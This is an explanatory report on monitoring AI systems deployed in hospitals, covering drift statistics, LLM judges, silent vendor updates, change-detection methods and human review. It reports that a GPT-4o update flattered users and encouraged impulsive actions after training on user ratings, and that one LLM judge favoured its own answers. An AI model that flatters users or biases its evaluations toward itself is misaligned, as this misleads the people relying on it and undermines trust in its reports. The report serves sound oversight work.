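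A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence across cases instead of judging each month alone. After each case, the running total changes by the logarithm of the result's probability at 80% sensitivity divided by its probability at 90%. A missed case adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69, and a caught one subtracts 0.12, since ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12. The total cannot go below zero. At 90% sensitivity it tends to fall back towards zero, while at 80% it rises by an average of about 0.04 per case until it reaches the alarm level. That still takes dozens of cases if the alarm level is high enough to keep false alarms rare.

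### How many cases it takes

*Sample sizes required*, in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), derives the standard formula for the number of cases needed for a single test of sensitivity. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters.

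n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.8. The values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%.

1. √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.4935.
2. √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and 0.842 × 0.4 = 0.3368.
3. The sum is 0.8303. Divided by 0.1, it is 8.303.
4. The square of 8.303 is 68.9, so the hospital needs 69 true cases.

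If 1% of the people screened have the disease, finding 69 cases means following about 6,900 people to a known outcome. A clinic that screens 500 people a month would need nearly 14 months. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, it would need 253 cases, or about 25,300 people, and more than four years.

The formula is an approximation. NIST suggests using it only when at least 5 successes and 5 failures are expected, and here the expected number of misses is 6.9. An exact calculation is slightly less favourable. With 69 cases, the hospital should raise an alarm at 12 misses, which gives it a 75% chance of detecting the fall.

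In the imaginary risk tool's population, 500 patients have the event each month, so the tool would have 69 true cases within five days. Having too few cases is therefore mainly a problem for rare conditions, small organisations and small groups of patients.

To measure sensitivity, the hospital has to learn the outcomes of patients whom the tool did not flag, because some of them may be cases it missed. These patients are the least likely to have further tests, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked may come to light only years later, when the patient has symptoms.

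### Late labels, hidden groups and false alarms

Any wait for the outcome adds to the time needed to collect cases. In Kopanitsa's systems the wait ranged from a day to eight weeks. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect on a simulated mental health classifier, with an alarm that went off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay it went off several steps later. With a delay of a month or a year it did not go off during the simulation, partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks. A longer run would have produced an alarm eventually, but the model would have made bad predictions in the meantime.

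Treatment can distort the labels that do arrive. When the risk tool's alerts lead to treatment that prevents events, its sensitivity appears to fall, and a control chart would show this as a loss of performance. A hospital that switched off the tool in response would no longer prevent those events.

Averages can hide a failure in one group of patients. Suppose 50 of the risk tool's 500 monthly events occur in dialysis patients, and its sensitivity among them drops from 80% to 50%. The tool now catches 25 of their events instead of 40. Overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 77%, which is still above the 74.6% lower limit of the hospital's control chart, so the chart probably raises no alarm. A separate chart for dialysis patients would almost certainly raise one in the first month.

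Separate charts for every group would help, but they produce more false alarms. With 20 charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, staff would investigate about 12 false alarms a year. Setting the limits three standard deviations from the average would reduce this to roughly one every three years, but real losses would take longer to show. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that adjust for many simultaneous tests. These limit false alarms, though they don't make up for the missing cases. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may only glance at the next alarm, even if it is real, a decline in response known as *alert fatigue*.

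Monitoring can still catch large, sudden failures in common conditions fairly easily. Slides published by the US National Academies describe a home-built monitor for a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor showed a rapid drop in the product's performance after its use expanded to other hospitals. The slides give no cause because the investigation was still pending.

### A monitor shared between hospitals

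Because labels are hard to get, some developers try to monitor models without them. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one such system at two British National Health Service sites. FAMOS is federated, meaning each hospital processes its own images and shares only aggregate results. The company that owns the system, Newton's Tree, employs some of the researchers.

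The researchers ran old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products as if the images were new. Results reached the monitoring dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived, so the technology works in that sense. It could also spare hospitals from building a separate monitor for every product.

It is less clear how well FAMOS detects problems. It looked for unusual images by converting each X-ray into a set of numbers and measuring its distance from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site, and most of those 78 had real faults, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers had set the threshold close to the 90th percentile of those same images' scores, so the system was bound to flag nearly a tenth of them. This is a useful check on image quality, but it provides little information about change over time.

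To monitor the AI's outputs, FAMOS used CUSUM charts that adjusted for each patient's age and sex. Each finding the products could report, such as a mass in the chest, had a chart that raised an alarm if the odds of the AI reporting it seemed to have doubled or halved. There were four alarms in all. Some may be due to chance, because each test had a false alarm rate of about 5% and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Eighty such tests on stable products would produce four false alarms on average.

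FAMOS also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's findings. Eight readers, four at each site, each judged 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, where experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, acceptance did not rise. At the second, where junior doctors fitted the task around their clinical duties, the modelled acceptance rate rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. The rise could be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong, or it could be justified trust. The study could not distinguish the two because it had no independent record of which findings were correct. No single reader's acceptance rate changed enough to cross the control limits.

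The results on images and outputs come from the first site only, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and the researchers went to collect the second site's data after that. Luis and colleagues call this an important operational finding. A hospital that learns of a problem two months later could lose its evidence in the same way.

The study shows that hospitals can run a shared monitor, but not that the monitor would catch a failing product. Neither vendor updated its model during the study, and the researchers did not introduce any faults to test whether FAMOS detected them. A more informative test would insert known failures of different sizes and measure how many the monitor detected and how quickly.

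### What practitioners told NIST

These problems are familiar well beyond hospitals. In 2025 a NIST unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held three workshops on monitoring. One was for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of its AI consortium. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combine the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories:

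- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether the service runs reliably;
- human factors: how people use the system and what they make of its outputs;
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows laws and internal rules;
- large-scale impacts: what it does to society.

The PSI and control charts for accuracy belong to the first category. Participants seemed fairly sure what to monitor there and wanted better ways to monitor it. The obstacles included missing baselines, a lack of reliable labels and the cost of following cases for a long time. Human factors had the longest list of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest researchers may have neglected the subject. Even asking users for feedback is difficult, because most ignore pop-up surveys and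 those who answer tend to be unhappy.

Other barriers affect all six categories. The most basic is the lack of trusted standards for how to monitor. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Measures that suit one use may not suit another, which makes it hard to build common tools.

The deploying organisation cannot see inside the vendor's model, and the vendor does not know how customers use the model unless they share that information. Privacy law may forbid customers to share logs that contain personal data. Some uses are hidden from both, such as when employees ask a chatbot work questions through their personal accounts.

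Incentives often work against monitoring. Vendors have little reason to build it unless customers will pay extra, and an organisation that reports an incident may harm itself to help others. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study that was exempt from full ethical review. Monitoring also needs computing power and qualified staff, and it costs more if people have to check the outputs. New features arrive faster than organisations can work out how to monitor them.

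The report lists what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common each difficulty is or which matters most. It is also not fully independent of the academic literature, since it cites Dolin and colleagues for the points about missing labels and drift. It is useful partly for the questions that remained open after three workshops, including who should do the monitoring and how often. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

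### Outputs with no single right answer

The methods described so far assume that an output eventually proves right or wrong. That is often untrue of generative AI, which produces text or images. Two summaries of the same hospital stay can both be good while sharing few sentences, and a third can be dangerous because it leaves out one drug. No later event shows which was best. The same system may also give different answers to the same question, so a single bad answer does not prove that anything has changed.

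Older automatic measures count the words that an output shares with a reference text. This is a poor guide in medicine, where "no sign of fracture" and "sign of fracture" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. Expert review is better but expensive, and experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians judged pairs of AI answers to real questions from doctors. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed about 75% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was between 23% and 38% on four of the five criteria, and 9% on the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer.

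### Models as judges

A cheaper option is to have a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, grade the outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 health care studies that did this, only 7 of them from 2024. When researchers compared these LLM judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. The judges may favour the first answer they read, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or answers from related models. Randomising the order of the answers and hiding which model wrote each one reduce some of these biases.

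A judge used for monitoring must above all notice a decline, and *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that LLM judges would. The researchers compared LLM judges with radiologists who had counted the errors in chest X-ray reports. Most judges reported too many errors when the radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when they had found more. If reports got worse, such a judge would understate the decline. In another test, the researchers inserted errors into correct reports. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. A radiologist who relies on a drafted report could easily miss an omission too, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

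Training a judge for the task helped, but only on similar data. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Their specially trained judge scored 0.578 on reports like those in its training data, higher than any other judge they tried, but 0.185 on a different set. A judge can therefore get worse when the data changes, just as the systems it monitors can.

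Another approach is to combine several models into a jury, in the hope that their errors cancel out. This helped somewhat for radiology reports, where a weighted combination of three judges reached 0.509, compared with 0.463 for the best single judge using the same instructions. Feng and colleagues got a much worse result. Their LLM judges mostly agreed with the physicians on which of four AI tools was best but disagreed about the rest, and the jury's average tau was −0.067. One judge, GPT-5.5, strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. With only four tools to rank, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.33, so the jury's average is imprecise, but it is still far below what a hospital would want from a replacement for its experts.

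A jury of LLM judges cannot correct errors that its members share, and when they all err in the same direction, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 AI answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, each passing 10 to 16 answers that the clinician failed and failing only 1 to 4 that the clinician passed. The sample is small, and another clinician might have been more lenient.

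*AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly concludes from similar findings that a judge should be checked against physicians separately for each criterion. A judge that recognises complete answers may be bad at recognising unsafe ones. A hospital could then use the judge for the criteria on which it does well and keep human reviewers for the others.

The FDA is now paying for a much larger test. Cognita Imaging will build a jury of LLMs to grade human- and AI-written radiology reports from about a million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The 18-month contract began on 22 June 2026, so results may not arrive before the end of 2027. Cognita is affiliated with Radiology Partners, a radiology company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

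The test's main advantage is its size. A finding that occurs in 1 of 10,000 exams would appear about 100 times in a million exams, more than the 69 cases needed to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity. An ordinary study with human readers covers a few hundred exams and would probably include no such cases.

The plan is to send radiologists the reports with large discrepancies and those on which the judges disagree in clinically important ways. This uses their time efficiently, but errors that every judge overlooks would never reach them. To estimate how many such errors there are, radiologists would also need to check a random sample of the reports that the judges passed. The judges are also software, so if a vendor updates one partway through, the grades may change even for identical reports.

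## How vendors change a product after it is approved

Vendors usually keep changing a commercial AI product after its release. They improve it, repair it, move it to other hardware and eventually withdraw it. A *silent update* is a change to a product in use that the vendor does not announce early enough for the deploying organisation to test it before it takes effect. An update can be silent even if the vendor publishes it, because a hospital that reads about a change in a public changelog on the day it takes effect has no time to test it beforehand.

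### The layers of a product

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines and sends alerts about patients at risk. The assistant is built around a large language model, but its answers and alerts also depend on several other parts, and the vendor can change each part without changing the others.

| Layer | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
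| Underlying model | A new version replaces the old one | Any answer may change, including those the vendor meant to leave alone |
| Instructions | A new line asks for shorter answers | Answers leave out reasoning or warnings |
| Retrieved documents | The vendor adds a new set of guidelines | The same question gets an answer from a different source |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks questions about overdoses | Emergency doctors get refusals |
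| Alert thresholds | The vendor lowers the threshold | Nurses get more alerts, most of them false |
| Serving hardware and software | Requests move to different chips | Errors appear in some answers and not in others |
| Features in existing software | A "summarise" button appears in the patient record | Staff use an AI tool that no committee has reviewed |

The instructions, or *system prompt*, are text that the vendor places ahead of whatever the user types. One new sentence there can alter every answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the vendor's computers.)

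Changing a threshold has a more predictable effect. If the vendor of the imaginary risk tool lowered its threshold so that sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% and specificity fell from 90% to 80%, the tool would catch 50 more patients with the event each month and raise 950 more false alerts. Total monthly alerts would rise from 1,350 to 2,350, but a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not notice the change.

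To save money when *serving* a model (running it to answer requests), a vendor may store the model's parameters with fewer digits, which can make it less accurate. Vendors also choose settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes a method for auditing such services, reports that honest providers differ in these choices and usually don't document them.

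New features in existing software easily escape review. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a July meeting of about 50 health executives, academics and sponsors in Los Angeles. Speakers described AI features that had become active in finance and personnel systems already under contract. Many of these features had no FDA approval and no one required to monitor them. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, expects that nearly every product a health system buys will soon include an AI model that updates on the vendor's schedule.

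Different companies may control different layers of one product. A vendor that builds on another company's model can pass on a change that it did not make and may not know about. Changes can also come from outside the AI product, as when the mammography machines in Grampian received new software.

### Version pinning and forced moves

*Version pinning* means keeping a service on one model version until the customer chooses to switch. Each request from the customer's software includes a model name. If that name refers to a specific release, the vendor should keep using that release after a newer one comes out, and the customer can test the newer one before switching.

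Pinning covers little beyond the underlying model. The vendor can still change the filters, the serving software or, in a finished product, the system prompt. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the Chauvin paper, recorded the probabilities that commercial services gave to possible next words. Between June and December 2025, it found three changes in the version of DeepSeek-V3-0324 hosted by the company Fireworks, even though the model's name includes its release date. It also found one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure and one in xAI's grok-4. Some such changes are harmless. On one service, the words changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text.

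Vendors also eventually retire pinned versions. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and recorded the change in its public changelog. A customer who missed the entry would still have received answers, but from a model that nobody in the organisation had tested. An error message would have been more disruptive, but it would have alerted somebody to the change. The customer's best protection is a long period in which both versions run, so that it can compare them before the old one is retired.

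### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.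 That is plausible, though the company published no experiment that separated the effect of each change.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured flattery, and managers relied on the test results, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

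Users noticed within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of uncritical praise, even for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's staff were also watching user feedback, and by Sunday they could see the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

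Over those five days, users had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. An organisation that ran its tests on Monday morning would have learned little about the version it had approved or the one released on Friday. It would also have had little warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company admits that its release notes contained too little information.

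### Three faults in serving Claude, August and September 2025

The changes described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* were all unintended. The company serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip and through several cloud services, and the faults were in that infrastructure.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user who had reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

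On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip began to produce stray characters, such as Thai words in the middle of an English answer. A third fault began that day or the next (the account gives both dates). The software chooses each word from a shortlist of the most probable candidates, which it finds with a fast approximate method. An engineering change exposed a bug that sometimes made this method drop the most probable word. Anthropic had unknowingly been hiding the bug since December 2024 with a temporary fix for a related problem, and removed that fix because it believed it had solved the underlying cause.

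Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its own tests had not shown the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the traffic change.

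Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished applying the fix to its own services on 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. On 12 September it announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). Chauvin and colleagues write that the faults remained undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of requests at their peak. This is accurate but could mislead, because the peak came near the end. For most of August the faults affected 0.8% of requests, which is much harder to detect.

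### Claude Code, spring 2026

In March 2026, users complained again that Claude Code had gotten worse. This time the cause was in the product built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, none of which affected customers who used the same models directly through the API.

On 4 March the company lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which determines how long the model works before it answers, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message to users, but most kept the new default. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour's pause, to reduce the cost of returning to an old session. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April the company added a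 line to the system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problems with the length limit. Anthropic found its effect only later, when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company says that specific examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems.

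An organisation that had approved Claude Code with a particular model would have found its paperwork correct throughout, because the model's name and version were the same the week after the bug as the week before.

| Change | Layer | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Model | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests go to wrong servers | Serving | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
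| Stray characters | Serving | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Code works less hard by default | Product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its reasoning | Product software | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code shortens its answers | Instructions | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The flattery reached every ChatGPT user within two days and lasted five days, while the misrouting began with fewer than 1 in 100 requests and lasted about 30 days. Both problems became conspicuous enough for a vendor to write about, so they don't show how many smaller changes went unnoticed.

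### Tests for a changed model

Customers suspected such changes before vendors began to report them. In 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested AI services other than language models and found significant shifts in a third of them. Their 2023 study compared versions of ChatGPT released a few months apart. It attracted much more attention because performance on some tasks had changed a lot, and many readers concluded that the model was getting worse.

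The main objection was that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. If a model starts to put formatting marks around the programs it writes, its answers will fail a test that runs the whole answer as a program, even though the code inside is as good as before. That makes the test a flawed measure of the model's ability, but the same change would still break a hospital's software if it expects the old format.

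Later researchers have mostly tried to detect whether a model has changed, without judging its quality. Chauvin and colleagues designed a test for this, called B3IT, that needs only the model's answers and costs very little.

A language model gives each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a score *z*, and chooses a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, and the vendor then changes the model in a way that raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split between the two tokens moves from 50:50 to 50.25:49.75, and a customer would need more than 100,000 requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model practically always gives the same answer. If the scores had been a full point apart, the model would have chosen the higher-scoring token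 every time at this temperature, both before and after the change, and nobody could have detected the difference.

The test therefore depends on finding prompts that produce a tie:

1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep the ones that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each answer comes back.
3. From then on, send each of the five three times a day, or every hour, and compare the answers with the record.

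An unchanged model that chooses evenly between two answers will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so this result on a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that all five prompts do this on the same day is 1 in 1,024. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but they occur in practice because computers round the scores and the hardware adds small variations. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial services.

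The researchers tried the test on open models that they had altered themselves. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 at telling altered models from unaltered ones, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only the model's answers cost $67 and reached 0.88. They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One was Together AI's redirect, which the company's changelog confirms. Two others may reflect a similar switch, and the rest have no such confirmation. The researchers chose cheap services to keep costs down, so the rate could be quite different for the vendors that supply hospitals.

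B3IT often detects a single extra step of training, a change that may have no practical effect. A hospital should therefore treat a detection as a reason to run its own tests rather than as a failure. The method also requires the tester to set the temperature and see the first token, which a finished product may not allow. It failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning.

*Model substitution* is a harder problem. A dishonest provider may answer only some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that the probabilities a model assigns to its output give stronger guarantees than the answers do, but few services reveal them. *API-TAIL* uses only the answers. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model, uses it to measure how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers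 that still look unusual.

With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, this method raised false alarms on at most 7% of audits at each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method requires a copy of the model, so it cannot be used on the closed models in many commercial products.

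An organisation without the staff to do this itself could consult a public monitor. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one, Stability Arena, which repeatedly compares commercial services with a stored baseline and publishes the changes it detects.

### What 200 test cases can show

A hospital needs its own test set to check whether the assistant still answers its doctors' questions well, because none of these methods measures that. For example, the set might contain 200 questions with agreed criteria for a good answer, and the assistant might meet the criteria on 90% of them at approval.

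The standard error of that result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.0 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 × 3.0, or about 6 points, which is 12 questions. The hospital is likely to detect a real loss only if it is larger than that. With 200 questions in each run, the chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% is about 80%.

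This calculation treats the two runs as if they used different questions, so that one run might happen to get harder ones. If the hospital asks the same 200 questions before and after an update, it can compare the results question by question, and differences in difficulty cancel out. Here is an example in which the pass rate falls from 90% to 86%:

| | Passes after update | Fails after update | Total |
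|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Failed before | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The 190 questions with the same result both times don't show whether the update helped or harmed. Of the 10 that changed, 9 got worse. If the update made no difference overall, each of the 10 would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or about 2%. Statisticians call this *McNemar's test*. It detects a 4-point fall that would have been dismissed if the runs were compared as independent.

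Pairing helps less if the assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If 20 questions got worse and 12 got better, the pass rate would again fall by 4 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. A hospital should therefore run the old version twice before the update to find out how many results change even when the version doesn't. It can do this only if it has kept the result for every question and the vendor still offers the old version.

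Even a paired test would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault for most of August. With 0.8% of requests misrouted at random, a 200-question test would include one or two of them on average and have a 20% chance of including none. Sticky routing could also have kept the whole test on healthy servers while other users had trouble all day. In the worst hour, if half of the misrouted answers had failed, the pass rate would have dropped from 90% to about 84%.

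OpenAI had extensive tests for GPT-4o but none for flattery, so more questions of the same kind would not have helped. A hospital could add questions in which a doctor confidently states a wrong diagnosis, to see whether the assistant agrees, but it would have to think of this before the update.

### What a contract can require

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes sample contract terms for updates. The council is a US coalition of health care organisations and companies, and employees of device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific helped to write the guide alongside hospital staff. Its terms include:

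- at least 30 days' notice of a planned update;
- release notes that cover all changes to functions, security and the AI model;
- a test environment, where the hospital can try the update before it reaches patients;
- a right to delay or reject an update that does not meet the hospital's criteria;
- help from the vendor in going back to the previous version if the new one performs worse;
- at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a product's end of life.

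The vendor would also have to say whose models, data and interfaces it uses and report changes in those relationships. This matters when one company makes the product and another makes the model.

These terms would help most with deliberate changes to a model or its instructions. They would not have helped with Anthropic's faults in 2025, since no vendor can give 30 days' notice of a bug, and few would list a routine change in traffic as an update. A separate clause in the guide is more relevant to such faults because it requires the vendor to report model failures and performance anomalies within 2 hours if they are critical and within 24 hours otherwise. But a vendor can't report a fault until it knows about it, and Anthropic took weeks to find out.

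The guide shows what hospitals might ask for, but they may get far less. It describes one-sided contracts and vendors that refuse to sign the standard US agreement on protecting patient data. A vendor that runs a single version for all its customers also has a practical reason not to let one hospital stay on an older version, because it would then have to maintain both.

Vendors have accepted part of the case, at least in public. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. Anthropic promised broader tests and gradual release for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. Neither promise includes a right for customers to refuse an update.

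Anjella Shirkhanloo, privacy counsel at the software company Alteryx, argues in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that contracts should require vendors to disclose model updates. She warns that undisclosed updates can introduce unexpected biases.

Hospitals doubt that they could use all these rights if they had them. A hospital with nobody to run the tests can do little with thirty days' notice. Digital Health Insights reports McCaney's view that no health system can monitor every product, so each will have to choose its partners partly by who does the monitoring for it. She said UCLA Health's IT workforce has grown from under 300 before it adopted Epic's record system in 2013 to more than 1,000, without a matching rise in what the organisation is paid for care.

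### When refusing an update does harm

A hospital that rejects an update keeps the faults the update would have fixed. The second version of Epic's sepsis model was more accurate than the first, so the organisations that stayed with the first probably had more false alarms and more missed cases.

The argument is strongest for security, because once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and every customer that has not installed it becomes an easier target. The guide says that security patches need a faster route but is unclear about what that route is. Its main text suggests 72 hours' notice before a security patch, which would delay an urgent fix by three days. Its sample terms instead suggest that the vendor supply emergency patches within 72 hours, which would speed up the fix. A hospital that copies the wording should decide whether it wants the notice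 period or the deadline.

Waiting briefly is more useful for changes in behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model and Anthropic withdrew the length limit, each within five days, so a customer able to hold back every such change for two weeks would have avoided both. It would still have been exposed to the misrouting, because that involved no new version to hold back.

It makes sense to install security fixes at once and to test changes in behaviour before installing them, but the customer can do this only if the vendor delivers them separately. If a vendor puts a security fix and a new model into one release, the hospital must take both or neither. A contract could require separate releases, or at least a version of the fix that works with the old model for a fixed period. For medical devices, a regulator can also approve certain kinds of change in advance, so the vendor doesn't need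 to file a new application for each one, but the hospital would still need to find out when the vendor had made such a change.

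## Why human reviewers catch fewer errors over time

Monitoring and update tests let some wrong outputs through, so many organisations also have a person check outputs before anyone acts on them. For example, a radiologist looks at the mammogram as well as the AI's score, and a doctor reads an AI-drafted reply before sending it. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that this person finds and corrects. Anyone who relies on human review when approving a system assumes that the catch rate will stay high.

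At least five things can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, though people tend to blame fatigue. A remedy for one cause may have no effect on another. For instance, a rest break won't help a nurse who has stopped believing the alerts.

### Five causes that get called fatigue

*Vigilance decline* is a loss of attention during a long watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour session. Regular breaks largely prevented the decline.

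The *rare-target effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and it occurs even in people who are not tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated search of airport baggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe applies this to breast screening and considers an AI that removes half of all mammograms from the radiologists' queue. If 0.4% of the women have cancer, the share among the remaining images can rise to at most 0.8%, so cancer would still be very rare.

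*Alert fatigue* is partly a reasonable response to false alerts. About 70% of the imaginary risk tool's alerts are false, and a nurse who has learned this will respond less readily. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

*Automation bias*, or undue trust in a machine's output, can also make people miss what the machine leaves out. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer aid. When the aid failed to mention certain events, students using it responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid, although the gauges showed both groups the same thing. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine,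 quotes the team's explanation that people with automated cues put less effort into looking for other information.

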